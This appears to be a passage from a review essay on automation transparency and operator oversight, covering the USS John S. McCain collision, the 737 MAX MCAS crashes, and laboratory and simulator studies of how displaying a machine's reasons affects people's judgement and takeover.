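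The steering was working, but it was controlled from the console next to the sailor's own. His screen and the other sailor's both showed which station had control, in a small box of green text slightly larger than 12-point type, but neither of them noticed it.

The handover had also unlinked the throttles for the ship's two propeller shafts. Normally they were "ganged", so that moving one moved the other. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft, so the ship swung left into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*. Sanchez remembered seeing the rudders at zero while the ship kept turning. He and his second-in-command concentrated on the steering, which had given them so much trouble before.

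An emergency button added to the confusion. It gave steering control to the station where it was pressed, but many sailors thought it sent control to the station at the back of the ship. When a sailor there pressed his button, another on the bridge pressed his own, meaning to help, and took control back. The rear station regained control at 5:23:27. The tanker hit the ship 31 seconds later, killing ten sailors and injuring 48.

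The NTSB ruled out a steering malfunction, according to findings reproduced in PassageMaker. Pressing the emergency button at the helm when the trouble began would have restored the crew's control and probably prevented the collision. The board also found that the touchscreen design made the crew's errors more likely. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the board's observation that mechanical throttles give immediate feedback by touch. With a pair of physical levers, the crew could have seen and felt that the throttles were at different settings.

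Even so, the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and inadequate procedures. Several sailors on watch were on loan from a ship with a different steering system. The chief petty officer responsible for training them had received at most an hour of instruction. Some of the bridge team, particularly the lee helmsman, were acutely fatigued, and Sanchez had turned down advice to bring in extra crew early so that they could sleep.

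Accounts differ on how much training could have made up for the design. A Navy spokesman said the navigation system had not played a major role. In *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, ProPublica doubts that any amount of training would have been adequate and adds that the Navy's manual didn't mention the button for ganging the throttles. The NTSB's division of responsibility seems more convincing than either view. The crew's mistakes were easy to make on those screens, but a sailor who had practised the handover would have had a good chance of spotting them.

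The NTSB recommended that the Navy use computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, write down how to transfer control and how to gang the throttles (link them so they move together), and require sailors to show they could do both. The Navy began requiring captains to certify that their crews could transfer the controls. In 2019 it planned to fit physical throttles and simpler touchscreens to new destroyers and 32 existing ones over the next seven years.

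### The function missing from the manual

Boeing had not told pilots of the 737 MAX about one of the functions controlling their aircraft. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

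MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, could make it push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The Indonesian safety committee KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) confirms that neither the flight crew manuals nor the training covered MCAS.

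On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flew a MAX from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Soon after take-off the captain's control column began to shake, normally a stall warning. After the crew retracted the flaps, the nose repeatedly dropped. A third pilot riding in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain switched off the electric trim, which also disabled MCAS, and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

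After landing, the pilot reported the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light. He did not mention the shaking control column, the nose-down movements or the switches that had stopped them. KNKT attributes these omissions to his not fully understanding how the symptoms were connected. The engineer in Jakarta worked on the airspeed and altitude problem and returned the aircraft to service.

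A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept countering it with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trim the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little and pulled on the column with a force of up to 103 pounds. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

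During the flight, the Lion Air crew had a stall warning while their instruments showed fairly level flight at a relatively high speed. Their displays did not show that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing's certified design included an alert for this on every MAX, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Pilots trained on earlier 737s would have expected the alert, so its absence could have led them to rule out the real fault.

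The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, issued an emergency directive nine days later. It described the effects of a faulty sensor reading, including repeated nose-down movements, and instructed pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off.

The second crash, on 10 March 2019, involved more than an undisclosed function. The left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS pushed the nose down. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them. But because of the nose-down trim already applied, they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder captured two short electric trim commands, so the switches were probably back on. MCAS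 activated again and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board. Information about the fault had led the crew towards the right procedure, but they still had to carry it out on an aircraft that was very hard to hold level.

The NTSB criticised how Boeing had tested its assumptions about pilots. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement, so the test pilots did not also have to deal with the shaking column and the airspeed and altitude alerts. KNKT adds that Boeing expected pilots to respond within three seconds, and that it had not simulated MCAS's full movement at low speed. On flight 610, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first MCAS activation, but used the trim switches only after MCAS had moved the stabiliser for ten seconds.

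Neither agency attributed the first accident to MCAS alone. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), KNKT listed nine contributing factors. The sensor was misaligned, and the photographs the Denpasar engineer supplied as proof of a successful installation test came from another aircraft. The first officer had a record of trouble handling aircraft, and he took minutes to find and begin a checklist whose first steps he should have known by heart. The two pilots also communicated poorly.

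Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only when both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can now always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Boeing also announced updates to its manuals and pilot training.

### More information, more trust?

The Patriot crew already trusted their system too much. Knowing how broad its criteria were, or seeing how poorly the Tornado matched a missile, would have helped by making them trust the classification less.

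Sanchez made almost the opposite mistake. He had good reason to distrust a system that kept raising false alarms, but his distrust led him to choose a mode with fewer safeguards, and probably made it easier to believe the steering had failed when it was working. In Lee and See's terms, his trust lacked specificity. Seeing clearly which console was steering would have helped him far more than greater confidence in the system as a whole.

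The Lion Air pilots could trust the aircraft, but they could not judge MCAS itself because Boeing had not explained it to them. If they had known before the flight that one bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, they would probably have trusted the aircraft less and been better prepared to switch off the trim. The NTSB found that the existing alerts made it harder to identify the right response, and called for systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

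Of these cases, the flight from Denpasar comes closest to a controlled comparison. Both crews flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, and neither knew about MCAS, but the first crew landed safely. That crew had the advantage of an engineer's briefing on the aircraft's recent problems and a third pilot's help, and the captain tried the switches and saw that they worked. So operators can sometimes regain control from automation they don't understand, provided they can see the effect of their actions and have a reliable way to disconnect it. But the captain's lack of understanding still mattered, because the next crew took over an aircraft whose worst symptoms nobody had reported.

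Accidents are also a biased sample. Investigators see the flights and voyages where hidden information contributed to a disaster, but rarely the many where it made no difference. The Navy, for example, used its touchscreen system for years without a major incident. These cases can't show how often better displays would prevent accidents, and some of the remedies didn't depend on displays. Boeing's requirement that both sensors agree would have protected the passengers on flight 610 even if the pilots hadn't known about MCAS.

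## Do operators judge a machine's recommendations better when they see its reasons?

Researchers in a laboratory, unlike accident investigators, can give people the same kind of decision many times and change only what the screen shows. In the simplest experiments, a machine recommends an action and a person accepts or rejects it. Because the researchers know which recommendations were right, they can tell whether people have become better at judging the machine or only more likely to agree with it.

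The widest survey of this work is the systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues. They looked for experiments from 2000 to the start of 2021 that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. Of 1,575 articles, 17 qualified, the oldest from 2014. In six of the experiments people responded to a machine's proposals, in five they supervised a machine and stepped in when necessary, and in six they only watched it.

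People generally did better with more transparency, but not in every experiment or on every measure. In three experiments, people with more transparency made better use of the machine's good recommendations and rejected more of the bad ones, while a fourth found no effect. None of these experiments found a change in workload. More transparency slowed people's responses in one, sped them up in two and made no difference in the other. Supervisors also tended to benefit from more transparency, but the results for people who only watched were unclear.

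Workload was higher in only two of the 17 experiments. In one, eye tracking showed that people fixated on the fuller display for longer. In the other, people had more text to read and rated the work as more physically demanding. These results give little support to the fear that extra information will overwhelm operators, at least for displays that researchers designed carefully.

The review is a limited guide to real control rooms because twelve of its experiments, or 71 per cent, used people with no expertise in the job, typically students or local residents. The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, and their statistics were too patchy for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. The reviewers also excluded experiments that measured only trust, so the review can't establish whether people trust a machine more when it is more transparent.

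### Plans for defending a base

Two of the experiments on proposals came from IMPACT, a US military project to let one person control a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. Mercado and colleagues reported the first in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants defended a base using vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. For each mission, a software agent offered two plans and marked one as its first choice. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. The most basic display showed only the plans, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest included its uncertainty as well.

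Outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent, made the agent's first choice wrong in three of the eight missions. Participants made better choices as the display gave them more information, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. They also rated the agent as more trustworthy and more usable.

This set-up suits explanations unusually well. If the agent's stated reasons leave out something the operator knows, the operator has specific grounds for overruling it. The recommendations were also wrong more than a third of the time, which gave participants good reason to keep checking.

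Stowers and colleagues ran a similar IMPACT experiment and again found that people chose correctly more often when the display was more transparent, although according to the review they took longer to respond. Bhaskara notes that usability ratings rose in the first experiment when the display showed reasons and uncertainty, but fell in the second when it added uncertainty.

Trust didn't track performance either. Bhaskara reports that Mercado's participants trusted the agent more only once the display included its uncertainty. But Selkowitz and colleagues, testing a different machine, found that showing the agent's reasons increased trust and adding its uncertainty didn't increase it further. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two further tests of displays based on the SAT model, likewise reports that trust rose with transparency until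 the display added uncertainty. A flat trust rating doesn't necessarily mean the display failed, since Chen and colleagues never expected more transparency to increase trust.

More information could also make decisions worse, as it did in two of the experiments that Bhaskara reviewed, both by Wright and colleagues.

### Where to land six aircraft

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, reports a NASA experiment on a planner that recommends where to land when an aircraft can't reach its destination. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators, and each had to divert six aircraft under time pressure. The planner assessed the runways within 200 nautical miles of each aircraft and recommended the one with the lowest risk.

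The basic display showed the airport, runway, type of approach and distance. A second added the chance of landing at the first attempt, for example 55 per cent. A third also showed the reasons for that figure, including conditions along the route, on the approach and at the runway. With any of the displays, pilots could open the weather reports and airport charts to check for themselves.

Pilots trusted the planner most when they saw its reasons and least when they saw only its recommendation. They looked up the underlying data for more than 60 per cent of recommendations with the basic display, which showed only the recommendation, and for 28 to 44 per cent with the two fuller displays. When the planner rated its recommendation as low-risk, pilots explored other airports in 74 per cent of cases with the basic display and in under 40 per cent with the fuller ones. When it rated the recommendation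 as high-risk, they explored other airports about three-quarters of the time with every display.

The written reasons added little to this effect, since the probability alone reduced checking by about as much. It is also unclear whether transparency made pilots more likely to follow the recommendation. Sadler and colleagues conclude that it did, but the effect was not statistically significant. Agreement was already high, at 73 to 95 per cent.

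Less checking is welcome if the recommendations are good. In this experiment the planner always recommended the best runway by its own calculation, so the results can't show whether the pilots who stopped checking would have missed a bad recommendation. In a debriefing, one pilot suggested a better way for the planner to choose, but it was effectively the method the planner already used, so the pilot had evidently read the planner's reasons without learning how it decides.

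### Choosing between two vehicles

Researchers can test whether people catch bad advice only if the machine sometimes gives it. A group at the University of Western Australia, working with Australia's defence research organisation, has run a series of experiments with such a machine.

In each mission, a participant sends one of two uncrewed vehicles to a search area. The vehicles may travel by air, land or water, and each has three scores: how long it will take, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it will use. Lower is better on all three. Percentages on the screen show how much each score matters for that mission. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain, which change a vehicle's scores if they are on its path.

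An aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The participant picks one and then learns which was right. In the most recent version, the Recommender is right 80 per cent of the time. When it is wrong, it has either left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect.

In an invented mission, time and discoverability each carry 40 per cent of the weight, and fuel carries 20 per cent. Without rain, an aircraft would take 12 minutes and a boat 16. The boat is harder to discover, while the aircraft uses less fuel. But rain on the aircraft's path adds eight minutes, so the boat is better on time and discoverability, which together carry 80 per cent of the weight. If the Recommender misses the rain, it will count the aircraft as better on time and fuel, which together carry 60 per cent, and make the aircraft Plan A.

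The low-transparency display is a table whose taller rows mark the more important scores, and it gives no direct sign of the mistake. The high-transparency display adds which vehicle the Recommender rates better on each score, and a bar graph of how it reached that rating. Above each bar is a symbol for every condition the Recommender included, with the amount that condition added or subtracted. In the invented mission, the aircraft's time bar would show 12 with no rain symbol above it, although the map shows rain on the aircraft's path. A participant who compares the graph with the map can see that the Recommender left out the rain.

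In some missions the recommendation contains a mistake too small to change which vehicle is best, so participants have to work out whether a mistake matters before rejecting a recommendation.

### Better judgement or readier agreement?

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, gave this task to 73 students. The students accepted 92 per cent of the right recommendations with the fuller display, compared with 88 per cent with the shorter one. This share, the *hit rate*, doesn't by itself show better judgement, because it would also rise if students started agreeing with everything. The students were no better at rejecting wrong recommendations with the fuller display.

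Researchers separate the two possibilities with a pair of measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise. Let H be the hit rate and F the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is zero, larger shares give positive numbers and smaller ones negative numbers. Then:

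*Sensitivity:* d′ = z(H) − z(F)

*Bias:* c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well someone tells right recommendations from wrong ones. It is zero for a person who accepts both equally often. Bias measures a person's general tendency to accept or reject recommendations, and is negative if they tend to accept them.

The hit rates in the next table match those in the experiment, but the values of F are invented. For the shorter display, z(0.88) is 1.175 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is 1.43 and c is −0.46. The last two rows assume 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong.

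| Invented case | Shorter display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (H) | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (F) | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.43 | 1.48 |
| Bias (c) | −0.46 | −0.66 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 82.4 | 84.2 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted out of 20 | 8.0 | 9.4 |

The operator's sensitivity, or ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, has barely changed, but the operator accepts recommendations more readily and makes more correct decisions overall. Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so a small rise in the share of right recommendations accepted outweighs a larger rise in the share of wrong ones accepted.

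With the fuller display, the operator rejects 3.2 fewer good recommendations but accepts 1.4 more bad ones. Whether it is worth having therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a bad recommendation does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the shorter display is better, even though the operator gets fewer decisions right with it. An average accuracy score doesn't show this because it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

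The students' actual results followed a similar pattern. Their bias moved from −0.30 to −0.48 with the fuller display, and their sensitivity didn't change significantly. They rejected slightly fewer wrong recommendations, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that their design had hidden a benefit, because it shuffled together missions with the two displays and gave participants six seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared. In a second experiment, with 88 students, they put each display in its own block of 50 missions and dropped the preview. With the fuller display, hit rates again rose and correct decisions came faster, but participants still caught no more of the wrong recommendations. The overall difference in sensitivity just missed significance. In the last block, however, participants with the fuller display had better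 sensitivity than those with the shorter one, which suggests that the graphs take some practice to use.

### When people choose how much to see

The same experiments tested whether people would use the reasons better if they had to ask for them. The theory was that someone who asks for information has decided it is worth reading, and so will study it more closely.

Participants asked for the fuller display in 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. About a fifth never asked for it, although it appeared instantly and asking carried no penalty. Participants asked more often when they expected a mission to be hard. In the first experiment, they rated the missions where they asked for the fuller display at 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, against 3.9 for the others. Telling them that a mistake on a particular mission would cost them more of their bonus made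 no significant difference to how often they asked.

Letting people choose when to see the extra information made them no more accurate than giving them either display all the time. Tatasciore and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that people asked too seldom, since they tended to ask on the harder missions, where their accuracy would have been lower anyway. They also describe an earlier vehicle experiment in which people asked for the extra information on 68 per cent of trials. These people decided faster than those who had to step through all of it, trusted the system more, and were about as accurate. A button for showing reasons may therefore save time, but there is no evidence so far that it makes operators read the reasons more critically.

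### Six experiments combined

Since the two new experiments had given weaker results than their earlier ones, Tatasciore and colleagues combined all six of the experiments in which they had compared fuller and shorter displays on this task. They gave more weight to the more precise results. On average, the fuller display improved sensitivity and hit rates, sped up correct decisions, and reduced the workload that people reported. It didn't improve the rejection of wrong recommendations, and it made people readier to agree. They also rated the Recommender as more usable and trusted it more. (The trust result leaves out the first of the 2025 experiments, where participants saw both displays in the same block and rated them together.)

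On average, people judge this machine's recommendations better when they see its reasons, because they accept more good advice, not because they catch more bad advice. The display is a likely explanation. When the Recommender is right, the labels and outlined bars all support its choice, and the participant can confirm it quickly. When it misses the rain, those labels can be wrong too, so the display may make the wrong vehicle look like a good choice. The only clue is a missing symbol, and the participant has to go back to the map to notice it.

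People's trust in the Recommender rose even though it was equally reliable with both displays. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because they may have trusted it too little before, and we can't tell from ratings on a five-point scale which level of trust was right. But people didn't get better at catching errors as their trust rose.

One research group ran all six experiments, using one task, and the participants in the two 2025 experiments were students. The combined result also doesn't seem to include a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, which the group cites elsewhere as finding that more transparency reduced both sensitivity and the rejection of wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues note earlier findings that transparency doesn't appear to offset the harm that time pressure or a second task does to people's use of advice. An operator supervising four search aircraft would have to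 cope with both.

### Reliability, confidence and reminders to check

If people don't examine the display closely enough, a less reliable machine might make them look harder. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 193 people. Half used a Recommender that was 65 per cent reliable, and half used one that was 90 per cent reliable. Within each half, some saw only the Recommender's final scores, while others also saw how it had calculated them. A response counted as a hit only if the participant accepted the right vehicle and correctly said whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

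When people saw only final scores, they had a lower hit rate with the less reliable Recommender than with the more reliable one. Showing the calculations removed that gap, so a history of mistakes no longer led people to reject good advice. The calculations did much less to reduce overreliance. People who saw them rejected 76 per cent of the wrong recommendations from the less reliable Recommender but only 65 per cent of those from the more reliable one. People who saw only final scores rejected about the same share from the more reliable Recommender, 67 per cent. The 65 and 67 per cent figures are rough, because each person with that Recommender saw at most a dozen wrong recommendations.

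Seeing the calculations made no difference to how much people trusted the Recommender. On average, they rated their trust in the more reliable Recommender at 3.14 out of 5 and in the less reliable one at 2.30. The feedback they received after every mission was apparently enough for them to tell a better machine from a worse one. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had some resolution without the extra explanation. The calculations did improve people's decisions about individual recommendations, and Gegoff and colleagues found that people also made those decisions faster.

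A machine can also show the operator how likely it is to be right. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students each complete 200 missions with a Recommender that was right 75 per cent of the time. About half the students saw a label with every recommendation. "Highly confident" meant a 90 per cent chance of being right, and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent.

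The students used the labels, but the labels did not improve their judgments overall. When the Recommender was labelled highly confident, they accepted 91 per cent of its right recommendations and rejected 64 per cent of its wrong ones. When it was labelled only somewhat confident, they accepted 87 per cent and rejected 74 per cent. The labels changed how readily the students accepted recommendations (their bias) but left their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones (their sensitivity) about the same. The students also got no more out of the fuller display when the label showed low confidence, although the researchers had hoped they would.

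How much such a label helps probably depends on how often low-confidence advice is right. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which showing pilots the system's confidence did reduce their acceptance of wrong advice about ice on their aircraft. But low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25 per cent of the time, so a pilot could do well just by rejecting it. When such advice is right 60 per cent of the time, someone with no other information should still accept it, so rejecting everything labelled low-confidence would not work well.

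The fuller display did help in the 2024 experiment. Average sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and the bias towards agreement grew from −0.25 to −0.39. Students rejected 72 per cent of wrong recommendations with the shorter display and 73 per cent with the fuller one. Combined with the hit rates, this gives about 82.5 per cent correct decisions with the shorter display and 86.5 per cent with the fuller one. The students had been right 82 to 84 per cent of the time in practice missions without any aid. The comparison is loose, because they did only 20 practice missions and were still learning, but the Recommender seems to have been of little use when they couldn't see its calculations.

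Reminding people to be careful didn't help either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received a message whenever their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message didn't make them more accurate or increase the benefit of the fuller display. The display again improved accuracy, speed and workload, and increased trust.

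### Reasons that were always true

The Recommender is a simulation. The researchers designed its mistakes along with the missions, and they made the display match those mistakes. If it missed the rain, the graph always lacked the rain symbol, and if it miscalculated the effect, the display always showed the wrong number. The IMPACT agent was also simulated. NASA's planner was working software, but it calculated risk from a known set of factors, so its designers could take the stated reasons directly from the calculation.

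Participants therefore never had to judge whether the displayed reasons were the machine's actual reasons. Even so, students in the 2024 experiment accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations when they had the fuller display.

Explanations of trained models are not guaranteed to show which factors the model used. If a neural network ignored the rain but a separate explanation method still drew the rain symbol above the bar, a careful participant would compare the graph with the map, find nothing missing, and have more reason to send the wrong vehicle.

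## How does interface design affect an operator's ability to supervise and take over?

The Recommender and NASA's landing planner stopped at every decision and waited for a person to respond. An operator supervising four search aircraft gets no such prompt. The aircraft keep flying, usually correctly, and the operator has to notice when one goes wrong, work out what the problem is, and take control in time to help. A display that helps with one of these steps may not help with the others.

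### Design techniques for supervision

The simplest technique is to show what mode the automation is in and who has control. The unnoticed green text on the *John S. McCain* showed that position and prominence matter as much as content. On the coastal operator's map, each aircraft could have a solid outline while the autopilot flies it and a dashed one while the operator does, and a tone could sound whenever control changes. Person and machine can also share control. In two drone studies that van de Merwe and colleagues review, the operator might get a message to handle altitude and speed while the aircraft followed its flight path by itself. Participants who got this kind of information about what the aircraft could do had better situation awareness and reported a lower workload.

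Drawing the projected path saves the operator from extrapolating it. When the northernmost aircraft turns east, the operator can see whether it is projected to curve around the ice and back to the coast or fly straight out to sea. In the same drone studies, showing the past, present or projected flight path improved situation awareness, and there is some evidence that people began evasive manoeuvres sooner. But the projection starts from the aircraft's reported position, so an aircraft following a false GPS signal could appear to be on a normal route while flying somewhere else.

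Designers can also show when the system is uncertain or near the limits of what it can handle. One automated driving interface in the same review showed drivers the conditions in which the autonomous mode was available. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships. It describes a progress bar or chart heatmap that shows how much safety margin the ship's path-following and collision avoidance have under current noise conditions. A shrinking margin gives the operator some warning before the automation can no longer handle the conditions.

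The weakness of this technique is that designers can only mark the limits they know about. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists ways automation can fail even when none of its own parts are broken. The automation can work as intended in conditions its designers never planned for, enter a hidden mode, or mask faults in the equipment it controls.

Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it, which is a good reason to show the automation's status in the display that operators already use for the process. Suppose a tank leaks, and a controller keeps the level normal by opening the inlet valve from 40 to 70 per cent. If the picture of the tank also shows the valve, with a mark at its usual setting, the operator can see that the controller has opened it unusually far. If the valve setting is on a separate controller page, the operator has to suspect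 a problem before looking there.

### Showing what is physically possible

*Ecological interface design*, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, starts from the physical constraints on the work rather than from the automation. Designers work out which laws and limits govern the process, such as how much energy or water is available and where it can go. They draw these as shapes so that operators can see when a constraint is broken.

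For the search drone in the earlier example, an ecological display might draw a line around the landing site to mark the farthest points from which the drone could get home without using its 15 per cent reserve. The drone has 36 per cent charge and uses 2 per cent a minute, so it can fly for ten and a half minutes before reaching the reserve. On the drone's side of the site, where it would fly home into the wind at 36 km/h, the line is 6.3 km away. On the opposite side, where the wind would carry it home at 84 km/h, the line is 14.7 km away. The drone is 6 km out, just inside the line. If the wind rises from 24 to 30 km/h, the line on that side moves in to about 5.3 km, leaving the drone outside it.

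The operator can see from this that the drone has to turn back, without knowing anything about its planner. The line is just as useful if the planner fails and the drone flies on, because the operator can watch the drone approach the line and order it home. A display of the planner's reasons would help much less then, because the reasons would contain the same mistake. An ecological display still depends on its sensors, though, so a faulty wind reading would put the line in the wrong place.

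Licensed nuclear operators have tried ecological displays in a full-scope simulator. They monitored for unanticipated events markedly better than with conventional displays, which show the plant as a diagram of its equipment. The ecological displays made no difference on other kinds of task. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because procedures and alarms can cover the events that designers anticipate, but the physical limits shown on ecological displays also apply to events that designers don't anticipate.

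### Three experiments with nuclear operators

Some of the best evidence on supervision comes from three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). In the first two experiments, the automation worked on individual components. Interlocks blocked unsafe actions, controllers regulated quantities such as temperature and pressure, limitations and protections kept values within set bounds, and automatic programs switched groups of components on or off in sequence.

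The more transparent displays showed this automatic activity beside the components it affected. They also had separate pages for monitoring controllers and programs in detail, and messages about what the automation was doing. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that, across the two experiments, crews with these displays responded faster to upsets, detected more deviations in the plant, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. The crews rated their own situation awareness higher only in the second experiment, and only when spoken messages both reported an equipment failure and gave the reason for it.

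In the third experiment, described in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), an automated agent carried out procedures for the whole plant. It took the reactor from a cold start to 50 per cent power, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. In one condition, crews had to infer what the agent was doing from ordinary plant readings. In the other, they also had two displays showing the agent's current step, any alerts, its planned actions, and its past and current activity.

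The extra displays did not affect the crews' workload, overview of the process or success in reaching goals. Crews with the displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often.

Distraction is the most obvious explanation. A crew reading about the agent isn't looking at the plant, and the extra displays mostly showed the agent's actions rather than their effects. A list of completed steps could include "open valve" even if the valve had stuck. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites the experiment as showing that transparency can overload operators and distract them from core tasks. Distraction seems more likely than overload, because the crews' workload ratings didn't rise. Separate pages can't be the whole problem, because the successful displays in the first two experiments also included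 some.

The crews may also have left the checking to the agent. It did some basic monitoring for deviations, and a screen listing its alerts could have reassured them that it would catch any problem. The results fit this explanation about as well as they fit distraction.

The experiment's design may also have affected the results. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, and the researchers varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity as well as transparency. Jamieson and Skraaning also searched the data for times when crews had lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases out of 144 and concluded that the decline in performance they had expected from so much automation had not occurred. If crews were coping well without the extra displays, the displays had little to improve, which would explain the lack of benefit but not the missed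 deviations.

A better test of placement would give crews identical information about the same agent, on separate pages in one condition and beside the components it operates in the other. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from components to agents.

### Watching without being able to act

Participants in the autonomous squad member studies could monitor a simulated robot but had no way to correct it. They followed the robot on a video feed and a display of its status as it accompanied a squad of soldiers, and looked out for threats in the surroundings as a second task.

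Van de Merwe and colleagues collected mixed results. In one study, participants understood and predicted the robot's situation better when the display included hazards, constraints and uncertainty, though Skraaning and colleagues point out that these effects were small. In another study, adding the factors behind the robot's decisions didn't improve situation awareness. There was also little evidence that transparency affected how accurately people detected targets around the robot, so the fuller displays don't seem to have distracted them much.

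These studies provide little evidence about takeover because participants could not intervene. They had no reason to watch for the moment to step in, and understanding the robot better could not change what happened to it. An operator who can intervene might use the same display quite differently.

### Who decides when control changes hands

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) examined the change of control between operator and automation. Twenty-four rated Army aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. A program estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. It could automate a task when the estimate rose above an upper limit and hand one back when it fell below a lower limit. The automation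 performed its tasks at about 80 to 85 per cent, slightly better than a novice.

The transparent display had an extra panel that showed pilots the workload estimate and both limits and gave them some influence over the program's decisions. The opaque display had only a row of switches. In the voluntary conditions, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the forced conditions, the program made the handoff, and the pilot could not prevent or reverse it. Each pilot worked for ten minutes with each of the four combinations.

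Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent panel raised workload, and that voluntary handoffs improved both trust and situation awareness. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default for Army aviation. The averages they report support the conclusion about handoffs much better than the one about displays:

| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
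|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Time watching the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

In a study by Vogl and colleagues, pilots rated their workload almost the same in all four conditions. With the transparent panel, they scored higher on the warning lights and on multitasking, although the written conclusion is that transparency degraded both. The pilots' pupils also widened less, which usually indicates less mental effort. Comprehension was somewhat worse with the panel but projection was far better, and the written conclusion is again the opposite. Unless someone resolves these contradictions, the study is weak evidence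 that transparency overloads pilots.

Voluntary handoffs clearly improved comprehension with either display. The researchers measured comprehension by freezing the simulation and asking questions, including which tasks had been automated in the previous round. Operators who switched the automation themselves can remember this more easily, but anyone taking over also needs to know it, so the advantage is real.

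The result on trust needs more careful interpretation because it comes mostly from where pilots looked, while their questionnaire ratings barely changed. Vogl and colleagues treat less time spent watching an automated task as a sign of more trust. But the automation was far from perfect, and with forced handoffs a pilot might get the task back at any moment, so watching it closely may have been good judgement rather than a lack of trust.

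### Showing an assistive robot's goal

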